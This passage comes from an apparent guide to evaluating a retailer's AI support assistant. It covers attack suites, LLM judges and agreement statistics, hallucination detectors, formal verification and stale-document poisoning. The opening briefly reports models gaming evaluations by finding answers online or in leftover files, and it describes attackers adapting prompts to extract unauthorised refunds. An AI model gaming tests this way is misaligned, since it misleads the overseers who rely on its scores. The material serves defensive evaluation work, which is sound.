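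Models can also get high scores by exploiting the test setup. The guidance mentions models that searched for the answers online or found them in files left in the test environment. It recommends switching off internet access where the task doesn't need it, using language models to scan the records for cheating, and having people check a sample of the scan results. For the retailer, a simple precaution is to keep the expected refund amounts out of any database the assistant can search.

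### Automated attack suites

An automated attack suite, such as GovTech's set of 33,600 harder prompts, sends an application many prompts that have caused other systems to misbehave. The attack success rate is the share of prompts that work, and the safety score is the share that fail. Because the suite is the same each time, it is good at showing when a new version has lost a defence the old one had.

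The large number of prompts can make a pass look like stronger evidence than it is. GovTech made an average of 21 harder prompts from each of 1,600 basic ones, so many of them test nearly the same thing. If none succeeded, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the attack success rate at about 0.01% for 33,600 independent prompts, but 0.19% for 1,600. The appropriate limit lies between the two, and it applies only to attacks resembling those in the suite.

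Attackers adapt their attempts rather than choosing them at random. Someone who wants free refunds can see which attempts fail, change them and try again, and needs only one success before repeating the method or sharing it. A test suite replays known kinds of attack without adapting them. Goh and colleagues describe their tests as a rough assessment of simple or common attacks by an average or reasonably knowledgeable user, and warn that a perfect score doesn't mean zero risk.

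They add that an application with a poor score may still be fit for release, because measures outside the model can reduce the danger. Requiring customers to log in discourages casual abuse and lets the retailer suspend an account. The refund limit in the payment system caps each unauthorised payout at $100, even if the attack is new. A separate cap on refunds per customer would stop an attacker from collecting that $100 repeatedly.

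## Can one language model grade another?

The retailer's release gate requires a clear explanation of the outcome in at least 95% of test conversations. Ordinary code can't measure clarity, and people can't read thousands of conversations before every release. The team can use an LLM judge instead, but the judge's mistakes affect the score. A score of 95% is hard to interpret until the team knows how often the judge agrees with a careful person.

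### A grading prompt

A grading prompt sets out the criteria, the evidence and the form of the answer. The retailer's could look like this:

```
You are grading one conversation between a customer and a shop's
support assistant.

A language model grading another model's reply to a refund request could be given three criteria and a copy of the returns policy. First, the reply states whether the customer gets a refund, how much, and when. Second, it gives the rule behind the decision, and that rule appears in the policy. Third, if the customer has to do something, the reply states what, and by which date.

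EVIDENCE
The conversation, the returns policy, the order record and the
payment record follow. Use nothing else.

ANSWER
Return one JSON object. For each criterion, give a reason of at
most 20 words, then "pass", "fail" or "cannot tell".
```

Each criterion describes something a reader could point to in the reply. With a vaguer criterion, such as "the explanation is clear", the verdict would depend on how the judge model interprets "clear". The payment record lets the judge compare the reply with what the shop paid. If a record is missing, the judge can answer "cannot tell" instead of guessing. The verdicts are in JSON, a standard format for structured data, so software can read and count them.

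*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used a longer prompt of this kind to grade the safety of 15 reasoning models. The prompt lists 20 principles, such as privacy and child safety, and defines each score from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical risk) for every principle. The judge has to return exactly 20 scores with short reasons. If a score is missing or out of range, the software rejects the answer or tries again.

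### Why 97% agreement can mean little

To check the judge, people grade some of the same conversations and the team compares the verdicts. Here are made-up results for 1,000 conversations:

| | Person: faulty | Person: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: faulty | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Judge: sound | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The judge and the person agree on 970 of the 1,000 conversations, or 97%, but the judge catches only 5 of the 20 faulty ones. A judge that passed every conversation would have a higher agreement rate, 98%.

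Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

p_e is the agreement expected if each grader gave out the same number of "faulty" verdicts at random. In this example, both mark 2% of conversations as faulty. By chance, they would both choose "faulty" in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of cases and "sound" in 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04%, so p_e is 96.08%. Kappa is then (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.23. A judge that passed everything would get 0. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement.

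When nearly all the verdicts are the same, a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. Kappa also combines missed faults and false alarms in one number, although they have very different consequences for the retailer. The team should therefore report the judge's recall (here 25%) and its false-positive rate (here 15 out of 980, or 1.5%) as well.

### Studies in which judges match people

Some judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots behave in personal conversations, for example whether they flatter the user or claim to have feelings. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the replies of 26 models. To check its verdicts, six people labelled 90 replies, with two people per reply. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76).

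Li and colleagues had three people and two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, score 80 texts. On whether a model's final answer was unsafe, the average kappa was 0.74 between judges and people and 0.68 between people. On the reasoning that models wrote before answering, it was 0.71 between judges and people and 0.62 between people. Higher agreement doesn't mean the judges are more accurate than people, because a judge whose verdicts are close to the average person's can agree with each individual more than two individuals with different quirks agree with each other.

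Both samples are small. With 90 replies, the margin of error on 86.7% is about 7 points either way, and the judge's kappa with individual annotators ranged from 0.43 to 0.86. Each grader gave 20 scores to each of the 80 texts in *Chain of Risk*, or 1,600 in all, but the scores for one text aren't independent. Many of the scores were probably also easy to assign, since a question about poisoning someone plainly has nothing to do with software piracy.

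Huang and colleagues also ran a larger check on 180 new replies, 20 for each of the nine rules in their test. All three judges did worse than the human annotators:

| Compared with human labels | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 86.7% | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.4% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 0.44 |

The results varied widely between rules. Claude agreed with people 97.5% of the time on whether a reply invented a personal life for the chatbot, but only 70% of the time on whether it flattered the user. People agreed with each other about flattery 90% of the time.

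GPT-5.4 may not be a worse judge in general. Huang and colleagues had revised their criteria until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading, and another model may interpret the same words differently. If the retailer switches judges, it has to validate the new one from scratch, even if the new one is more capable.

The choice of judge hardly changed the ranking of the 26 models, but it did change their scores. Claude Opus 4.6 found violations in 28.5% of the checks on Claude Opus 5.5, while GPT-5.4 found them in 41.2%. A judge that ranks models well can therefore still be a poor test of whether a model meets a 95% threshold. The models were also fairly easy to rank, because their violation rates ranged from about 14% to 68%. Two versions of the retailer's prompt might differ by one percentage point, and a small change in the judge's errors could reverse their order.

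### Studies in which they don't

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on replies from models under deliberate attack. Two of the judges, Llama Guard 3 and Aegis, also serve as content filters. The judges classified about 51% to 59% of 2,746 replies correctly. Half of the replies were harmful, so guessing would score 50%. Changing the score threshold for labelling a reply harmful didn't solve the problem, because in some settings the harmful replies scored no higher than the harmless ones.

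Such errors can distort published results. Researchers often count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of many replies. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, it has a 99% chance of flagging at least one in a batch of 100. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives. The retailer could make the same mistake by running its attack suite many times and counting every flag as a successful attack.

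The accuracy figures don't apply to ordinary traffic, though. The full dataset has 6,642 human-labelled replies, all of which another judge had already flagged as harmful. The sample therefore left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to grade. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 replies as harmful.

Judges can also disagree with each other. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges the same replies and six yes-or-no questions about each. Some replies gave advice in regulated fields or made decisions about people, such as estimating a credit score. Others answered requests involving violence, crime or self-harm. The table gives the results for English, with raw agreement first and Krippendorff's alpha second. Alpha is similar to kappa but works for more than two graders.

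| Question about the reply | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse? | 99.8% / 0.40 | 95.5% / 0.90 |
| Is it safe? | 73.8% / −0.04 | 92.0% / 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 90.1% / 0.19 | 90.2% / 0.78 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82.2% / 0.13 | 80.6% / 0.52 |
| Does it explain itself? | 77.1% / 0.54 | 77.2% / 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85.4% / 0.19 | 53.8% / 0.03 |

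Raw agreement on helpfulness was about 90% for both kinds of reply, but alpha was four times as high for violence and crime. The judges agreed on the safety of advice slightly less than they would by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of these replies unsafe, with the explanation that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges were far more lenient. Raw agreement can be fairly high even when one judge dissents. If five judges passed everything and the sixth failed everything, 10 of the 15 pairs would always agree, so raw agreement would be 67%. The retailer can settle a disagreement like the one over advice by writing its own rule into the prompt.

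Other inconsistencies are harder to fix. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the Hindi translation of one reply unsafe because it lacked a warning, but marked the English original safe even though it lacked the same warning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read a sample of this judge's verdicts and found that it was better at identifying appropriate content than at detecting omissions. A support assistant can easily write a polite, accurate reply that omits the return deadline, so the retailer's prompt has a separate criterion for the next step.

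Running the same judge repeatedly won't expose errors like these. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people and two small judge models score 300 short answers from 0 to 100. Each model scored every answer three times.

| | Same score all three times | Correlation with people's average | Average overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points |
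| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points |

The people's scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, so human disagreement can't explain the gap. Llama was the more consistent judge but the less accurate one. Both judges are small and more than two years old, and they scored the general quality of answers from a very weak model, so their correlations with people are a poor guide to how well a current model would judge safety. But a newer judge could also repeat the same wrong verdict every time.

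### What could explain the difference

The favourable results come from recent commercial models given detailed criteria, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* and Tiwari tested older and mostly smaller models, including classifiers with their own built-in definitions of harm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply with a harmful request, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't have worked. The labels from a classifier trained on a different definition would differ from theirs even if it applied that definition perfectly.

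A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the mix of easy and hard cases. Suppose a judge is right on 98% of easy conversations and 55% of hard ones. If one conversation in ten is hard, its overall accuracy is 93.7%. On a test set with only hard conversations, its accuracy would be 55%, little better than a coin flip.

The questions also differed. Judges tended to do well on questions that could be answered from the text alone, such as whether a reply refused a violent request. They did worse on flattery, missing warnings and cultural sensitivity. None of these studies changed one factor at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

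The retailer therefore has to validate its judge on its own conversations, one criterion at a time. A random sample would show how the judge performs on ordinary traffic, and a separate batch of difficult cases would show where it makes mistakes. Both should include conversations that the judge passed. The team should not use these conversations to revise the grading prompt, for the same reason that it holds back test cases when revising the assistant's prompt.

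### Correcting the judge's count

Once the team has measured the judge's error rates, it can use them to correct the failure rate. Let θ be the true share of faulty conversations, r the judge's recall and f its false-positive rate. The judge flags a share r of the faulty conversations and a share f of the sound ones, so the observed rate q is

q = θr + (1 − θ)f.

Solving for θ gives

θ = (q − f) / (r − f),

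or, in words,

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the true rate of faulty conversations from the rate the judge flags, using the judge's recall and false-positive rate. Suppose the judge flags 8% of conversations, with a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The true rate is then (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 3.75%, less than half the flagged rate. In 10,000 conversations, 375 would be faulty. The judge would flag about 319 of them, along with 481 sound ones.

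The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate. With the same 8% observed and the same recall, the correction gives:

| False-positive rate | True failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3% | 6.1% |
| 5% | 3.75% |
| 7% | 1.3% |
| 9% | Below zero, which is impossible |

Recall matters much less here. If it were 83% instead of 85%, the true rate would be 3.85%.

The correction fails if the judge's error rates have changed since the team measured them. Suppose a new prompt makes the assistant's replies longer, and the judge now wrongly fails 7% of sound replies instead of 5%. The assistant still gets 3.75% of conversations wrong, but the judge flags 9.9%. Using the old error rates, the team would calculate a failure rate of 6.2% and might block a good version. If the judge instead wrongly failed fewer sound replies than before, the calculation could hide a real fault. The error rates can also change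 if more customers write in Spanish or if the supplier updates the judge. The human labels should therefore come from conversations with the version under test.

Even without any change, a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If people label 200 conversations as sound and the judge flags 10 of them, its false-positive rate is 5%, give or take about 3 points. The corrected failure rate would be 7.2% at the low end of that range and zero at the high end.

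Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, developed a method for getting more out of a small number of human labels. Constrained maximum likelihood combines a small set of conversations that both a person and the judge have graded with a much larger set that only the judge has graded. For any values of θ, r and f, each possible result has a known probability:

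| Who graded it | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Person and judge | Faulty, and the judge flagged it | θr |
| Person and judge | Faulty, but the judge passed it | θ(1 − r) |
| Person and judge | Sound, but the judge flagged it | (1 − θ)f |
| Person and judge | Sound, and the judge passed it | (1 − θ)(1 − f) |
| Judge only | Flagged | θr + (1 − θ)f |
| Judge only | Passed | 1 − θr − (1 − θ)f |

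A computer searches for the values that make the actual counts most probable, while keeping r and f within plausible ranges calculated from the human labels. The ranges narrow as labels accumulate. When labels are scarce, the ranges keep the search from settling on implausible error rates.

On real collections of toxic comments and unsafe replies, the method reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9%, roughly what 10% more human labels would achieve. A version that groups items by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%.

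The method is still vulnerable to changing error rates because it assumes that the judge errs at the same rates in both sets. If the ranges exclude the true rates, the estimate can stay wrong however many more conversations the judge grades. Shen and colleagues also show that the false-positive rate needs the most careful measurement when failures are rare. At a true failure rate of 3.75%, a one-point error in it distorts the estimate about 26 times as much as a one-point error in recall. The false-positive rate is measured on sound conversations, which are plentiful. Measuring a rate of 5% to within one point would take about 1,800 of them, or some 60 hours of reading at two minutes each.

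### Judges that look things up

A judge that reads only the conversation can't verify whether a refund went through. The retailer's prompt supplies the payment record, but someone has to anticipate which records each case will need. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that gather their own evidence with tools such as web search and code execution.

Suppose a customer writes that half an order is missing, and the assistant refuses a refund. The judge could look up the packing record, find that the order left in two parcels, and then check the carrier's tracking for the second one. Some of these judges follow a fixed sequence of checks, while others choose each check based on what they have already found.

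You et al. compared five evidence-gathering judges on three benchmarks and found that gathering evidence didn't consistently improve the results. The benchmarks mainly test whether a judge prefers the same answers as people, which may not require outside evidence. They could therefore understate how useful these judges would be for refund disputes.

An early mistake can also affect the judge's later checks. If the judge looks up the wrong order, those checks will use the wrong records, and the verdict will come with evidence that looks convincing. The tools also add cost and give another model access to customers' data, so the retailer should allow the judge to read records but not change them. The next section covers methods for checking an answer's statements against documents, and the errors those methods make.

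### When the judge and the assistant make the same mistake

Suppose the returns policy allows 30 days, but a footnote limits clearance items to 14. The assistant overlooks the footnote and promises a customer 30 days. If the judge overlooks it too, it will pass the reply and give a sensible-looking reason. This is a particular risk if the judge and the assistant are the same model.

Much of the research concerns a related problem, a judge's preference for its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges ranked medical answers from their own model higher than other judges did. No physicians graded the answers, so some may have deserved the higher rank. Not all judges prefer their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured its own answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured those of other models.

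A judge may also favour models from the same company. Huang and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as judges and found that Claude was about 4 points more lenient towards Claude Opus models, after allowing for GPT-5.4's greater strictness overall. This bias is small compared with the differences between the 26 models, but it would be large in a comparison of two versions of the retailer's assistant.

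Choosing a judge from another company should reduce this favouritism, but it won't remove mistakes that models from different companies share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges from different companies tended to misjudge the same items, even when they were different kinds of model. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when all the other judges were wrong about a reply, the remaining judge was right only about 17% to 30% of the time, far below its usual accuracy.

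A panel of judges helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. If three judges each get 10% of conversations wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they all get the same conversations wrong, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, and their unanimous verdicts look more trustworthy than they are.

Some biases that language-model judges share can be measured. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared ratings of how wordy replies were with the replies' length. The correlation was 0.87 for language-model judges and 0.44 for people. Adding judges to a panel wouldn't correct a bias they all share.

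The retailer can find shared mistakes only with evidence from outside the models, such as a delivery scan or a person's reading of the policy. Reviewers can start with the conversations on which the judges disagree. They also need to read a random sample of the conversations that every judge passed, because the clearance-item error would not show up as a disagreement.

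## Can software tell whether an answer is true?

An answer is true if it matches the facts, and grounded if the documents the model was given support it. Software can check groundedness because it has both the answer and the documents, but it often has no separate access to the facts. Suppose the retailer cut its return period from 30 days to 14 in October, and last year's returns page is still in the document store. The assistant could then give four kinds of answer:

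| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | "You have 14 days", from the current page | "You have 30 days", from last year's page |
| Not grounded | "You have 14 days", with no retrieved page giving a period | "You have 60 days", a figure on no page |

Researchers call both false statements and ungrounded ones "hallucinations", so a "hallucination detector" may test for either. Most of the detectors below test for groundedness, also called faithfulness. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of assistants that answer questions about company documents, scores faithfulness and correctness separately because an answer can have one without the other.

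### Checking claims against documents

Suppose a customer asks about returning headphones, and the assistant replies, "You have 14 days from delivery to return them. We'll refund you within five working days, and return postage is free."

A typical groundedness check first splits the reply into separate claims, so that a wrong detail can't hide in a mostly correct sentence. It then searches the documents for the passage most relevant to each claim, and a language model or smaller classifier decides whether the passage supports the claim:

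| Claim | Passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has 14 days from delivery | "Return items within 14 days of delivery" | Supported |
| The refund takes at most five working days | "Refunds take up to ten working days" | Contradicted |
| Return postage is free | None found | Not mentioned |

Finally, the software combines the verdicts. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the whole answer the label of its worst sentence, so this reply would fail. Under that rule, false alarms add up as they do across several release gates. If its errors are independent, a check that wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims will reject about 40% of sound ten-claim replies.

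The earlier steps can also go wrong. Splitting can separate "This doesn't apply to sale items" from the sentence that "this" refers to. If the search misses the only page that mentions free postage, a true claim about free postage will look invented.

Even with the right passage, support can be a matter of degree. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) distinguishes what a document states explicitly from what it only implies, and allows for statements that rely on outside knowledge. For example, the assistant might sensibly advise a customer to keep proof of posting, although the returns policy doesn't mention it. This advice would fail under the strict grading prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026), where a sentence passes only if the source directly supports or trivially implies every claim in it. The retailer has to decide how strict its check should be.

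### How well do the detectors work?

Chen and colleagues at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University built TRIVIA+, a test set of 3,224 answers that three language models gave to questions with reference material attached. Up to six people labelled each answer, sentence by sentence. Even trained annotators were right only about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two agreed.

The researchers then tested several detectors on TRIVIA+ and on older test sets. These are the F1 scores for finding unfaithful answers:

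| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on labelled examples | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 as judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| Consistency check using Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 |

The near-perfect score on HaluEval is misleading. Its wrong answers came from a model told to write them, whereas the errors in the other two sets are ones models made while trying to answer correctly. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of such benchmarks, points out that how a test set is built determines which errors it contains, and so limits what a score can show. A supplier's score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence of how a detector performs on real ones.

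The best detector on TRIVIA+, the Claude judge, caught 82% of unfaithful answers, but 40% of its flags were wrong. Its scores imply that it flagged about 29% of the faithful answers. If 3% of the retailer's replies were ungrounded, a detector with these error rates would raise about 280,000 false alarms a month, and only 8% of its flags would be correct. The retailer could probably do better, because Chen and colleagues selected questions that were likely to produce hallucinations, and the judge is a 2024 model.

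Long documents made detection harder. The judge's F1 fell from 0.71 when the reference material was under 1,000 characters to 0.62 when it was over 5,000, and the trained model's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Five thousand characters is less than two pages of print, and many returns policies are longer.

A detector's accuracy also depends on the subject. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports results on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 human-labelled test sets. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and MiniCheck-7B, a dedicated fact-checker, both averaged about 77% balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the mean of a detector's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims, so guessing would score 50%. Both models scored at least 84% on RAGTruth but only about 60% on ExpertQA, whose questions come from specialists in many fields.

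Missed errors tend to be subtle. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), GPT-5-mini missed 2,524 passages that people had marked as hallucinated. GPT-5.4 then classified 64% of these misses as mistakes by the human labellers, 14% as overgeneralisations, 11% as unsupported details and 7% as misattributions. An overgeneralisation by the retailer's assistant might be "You can return any item" when the policy says "most items". If GPT-5.4 was right, GPT-5-mini detects hallucinations better than its score suggests, but the two models may miss some of the same errors.

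Detectors also perform poorly when no single passage reveals the error. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) compared an LLM judge's assessments with people's, using records of AI agents doing industrial tasks. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was at least 0.595 for types of error visible in one place, such as a wrong fact, but at most 0.211 for types that required reasoning across several steps. Some of that gap comes from cases where qualified people could also disagree.

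### Asking the same question several times

A consistency check can work without any documents. The software puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and groups the answers by meaning. If the model is guessing, its guesses should vary. One measure of this variation is semantic entropy,

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the share of answers with meaning c. If ten answers all give a return period of 30 days, H is 0. If six give 30 days, three give 14 and one gives 28, H is about 0.90, and the software could flag the answer or pass the question to staff.

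Semantic entropy fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They scored detectors by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so their remaining errors may be harder for this method to catch.

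A second model can help catch errors, because different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. But that result comes from questions the models answered from memory. If both models are given last year's returns page, both will probably repeat its 30-day limit.

Consistency checks can also raise many false alarms. The one Chen and colleagues tested on RAGTruth caught over 90% of unfaithful answers, but only about 21% of the answers it flagged were unfaithful. Two good replies to the same customer may include different details, which a detector can wrongly flag as disagreement. The extra samples also add cost to every conversation.

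### Proving an answer from written rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares answers with rules in formal logic. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains how it works. Language models first turn a policy document into rules and variables, which people can review. For headphones, the retailer's rules might be:

```
(=> (> daysSinceDelivery 14) (not canReturn))
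(=> sealBroken (not canReturn))
(=> (and (<= daysSinceDelivery 14) (not sealBroken)) canReturn)
```

The symbol "=>" means "if the first part is true, so is the second". Suppose a customer writes, "My headphones arrived 20 days ago and I haven't opened them. Can I return them?" and the assistant says yes. Several language models separately translate this exchange into two premises (20 days have passed and the seal is intact) and a claim (the customer can return the headphones). A program called a solver then tests the claim against the rules and returns "invalid", because the claim contradicts the first rule.

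A claim is "valid" if it must be true given the rules and premises, and "satisfiable" if it could be either true or false. If the customer had said the headphones arrived ten days ago but had not mentioned the seal, a plain "yes" would be satisfiable, and the solver would show that the answer depends on the seal.

The solver's reasoning is mathematically sound, but the translation can be wrong. A "valid" verdict also covers only what the software translated. In an example from AWS, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might pass if the rules have no variable for a fake note.

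**The 99% figure.** At the service's release, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) advertised the number in its title. But An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a paper mostly by AWS staff, use 99% for something other than ordinary accuracy. They define soundness as

1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions).

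A check that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%. The researchers ran the service three times on each of 563 questions and answers about policy documents:

| Method | Soundness | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 99.4% | 14.9% | 1.8% | 42.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 55.0% | 8.8% | 67.0% |
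| SelfCheckGPT, a consistency check | 93.0% | 86.3% | 21.1% | 83.8% |

The service approved few wrong answers mainly because it approved few answers overall. Of its 179 approvals, 10 (5.6%) were wrong, compared with 7.3% of the Claude judge's approvals.

An and colleagues argue that low recall is acceptable where a wrong approval does serious harm, since the assistant can revise an unapproved answer or pass it to staff. On real company policies, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. However, the same service supplied the feedback and graded the results.

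These are the vendor's own tests, and nobody seems to have published an independent test of the service. Outsiders can't repeat the main test because AWS extended a public dataset and kept the extended version private. Most of the wrong answers in that dataset came from mechanically altering correct ones, and An and colleagues acknowledge that these may not resemble the errors models make in practice. This may also explain why SelfCheckGPT did so well, since a model asked again is unlikely to repeat an error that somebody else planted.

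The main test used rules that no person had reviewed. In a case study of the airline Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human review raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The case study tested only 62 items, and the reviewers had seen about two-thirds of them while revising the rules.

Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is slow for a support chat. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* adds that the service works only in English, can't check a reply while it streams, and reports its findings without blocking anything. The retailer might use it on the few answers that promise money, or in testing before release.

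### When the source is out of date

Suppose the customer with the unopened headphones asks about returning them after 20 days, and the search finds only last year's page. The assistant replies, "Yes, you have 30 days from delivery." A groundedness check would pass this answer because the page supports it. A consistency check would probably pass it too, because the model would read the same page each time. If the retailer had built its formal rules from that page, the solver would prove the answer valid. The customer would then return the headphones and be denied a refund.

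Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, studied this problem using 317 real changes to medical advice, law, software and platform policies. They added one outdated document to questions that a model had answered correctly on its own. The document made a Llama model answer wrongly 30% of the time and a Qwen model 37%, on about 50 questions each. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 changed 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading an outdated document.

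The retailer is in a worse position because its model has probably never learned the correct return period. The retailer also has good reason to tell the assistant to answer only from company documents, which makes replies more grounded but dependent on the quality of those documents.

Putting dates on the pages helps only a little. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document with a current date either before or after the rule changed, and the models' answers barely differed. But when the prompt stated when the old rule stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in at least 47. Ranking newer documents higher in search reduced these errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points if the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could rank the outdated document higher.

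The retailer should therefore remove the old page, or mark it "Applies only to orders before 1 October 2026" if some customers still need it. It could also keep the current return period in one database field, with a named owner, and use ordinary code to compare every return period the assistant quotes with that field. This check would catch the 30-day answer if someone had updated the field.

### When the answer leaves something out

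An answer can also mislead when a current document supports every sentence. Suppose another customer asks, "Can I return the headphones I got last week?" The assistant replies, "You can return headphones within 14 days of delivery. Return postage is free, and we'll refund your original card." All of this is in the policy, but another section excludes headphones once the seal is broken. This customer has been wearing the headphones all week, so the retailer won't take them back.

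A groundedness check tests only the claims in the reply, and the reply makes none about the seal. Some grading prompts require the judge to pass such an answer. The one in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) counts an incomplete answer as faithful if the documents support what it contains. *HumaniBench* (2025) instead penalises an omission that creates a false impression. That criterion suits the retailer better, but the judge can apply it only if it has the passage about the seal and recognises that the passage matters. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public statements, found that models were much less reliable at identifying how a message misleads when the answer depended on omitted information.

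Automatic repair may also cause omissions. Software that deletes every sentence it can't match to a passage could delete a correct warning. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measured how much text and how many claims survived repair, but not whether the repaired answers were complete.

Starting from the policy is more promising. Someone lists the conditions that a reply about headphones must mention, and a judge checks for each one. Formal rules can work similarly, because a reply that omits a condition can get a "satisfiable" verdict. Both methods depend on a complete list. In the Ryanair case study, the automatic translation turned "If your flight operated and you didn't travel, you're not entitled to a refund" into a firm rule and missed exceptions elsewhere in the document, such as for passengers denied boarding.

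### Which questions can software settle?

Software can settle a question if the answer is in a source that somebody keeps up to date, or if code can compute it from such a source. Code can answer "Has my refund gone through?" by checking the payment record, and "What is the last day I can return this?" by adding the current return period to the delivery date. In both cases, the retailer should have code produce the answer and let the assistant put it into words. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) divides the work in a similar way, using logic for constraints that a program can decide and less certain methods for free text.

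Other questions need someone who knows the field. A customer may ask whether a power bank is safe to use after falling in a bath, or whether a hairline crack is a manufacturing fault. The documents may not cover the case, and as Xu and colleagues note, some specialist knowledge is never written down. Written rules can also have more than one reasonable reading. Ryanair's policy offered a possible refund for delays of at least five hours, but did not make clear whether passengers who still took the flight could claim it. A solver can show that the two readings give different answers, but someone with authority over the policy has to choose between them.

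## Can unfair treatment be tested for automatically?

Software can test for some kinds of unfair treatment, but only by comparing many conversations. A paired-prompt test changes only a detail that suggests who the customer is, such as a name, and compares the replies. A group comparison uses actual customers' conversations to compare how often each group is refused, gets a wrong answer or complains.

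### Changing only the name

For a paired test, the retailer needs realistic refund requests and a way to signal the customer's group. It doesn't need to know anything about its real customers. The software sends each request twice, once from "Lakisha Washington" and once from "Emily Walsh", with every other word the same.

Suppose the retailer runs 1,000 pairs, each with a different request. The assistant refuses only Lakisha in 30 pairs and only Emily in 10, and treats them alike in the other 960. McNemar's test, which the retailer already uses to compare two versions, uses only the 40 pairs with different outcomes. If the name made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time. Lakisha's refusal rate is 2 percentage points higher, give or take about 1.2 points.

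Changed answers are evidence of bias when they favor one group over another, since a model can also change its answer when the prompt stays the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) measured this variation by repeating identical prompts. One Mistral model gave a different pain rating in 35% of the repeated pairs. Anyone who changed the patient's race and only counted different ratings could have mistaken this noise for bias.

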